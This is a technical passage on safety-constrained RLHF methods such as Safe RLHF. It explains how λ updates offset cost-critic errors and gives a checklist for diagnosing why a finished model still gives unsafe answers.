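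Of the possible causes of unsafe finished models, value bias has the least evidence. Safe RLHF and RePO use separate critics, while HC-RLHF and RAD use no critics, so none of the four has a mixed critic that could lag behind λ. Separate critics can still be wrong, but Safe RLHF partly corrects for their errors by updating λ from observed costs. Suppose the cost critic underestimates how much tokens differ in cost, so that a λ of 1.5 has the effect of 0.75. If average cost is then too high, λ keeps rising, and at 3 it has the effect intended at 1.5. The correction fails if training ends too soon, λ reaches its upper limit, or the critic's errors push the policy in the wrong direction.

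Even when the correction works, the policy may earn less reward than it could at the same average cost, because the critic's errors differ between prompts and tokens. Checking only whether the policy meets the constraint would not reveal the lost reward.

The cause of a disappointing run can be hard to identify, as Ji and colleagues found with Safe RLHF-V. A developer could separate the causes of unsafe answers by collecting one set of answers from the finished model and having people label them:

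- If the average training cost is above the threshold, the optimisation has failed, and the path of λ and the critics' errors are the places to look.
- If the average is below the threshold but many individual costs are above zero, averaging is the problem.
- If people label answers harmful that the cost model scored below zero, the cost model is wrong.
- If the harm rate rises on newly written prompts, the training prompts were too narrow.
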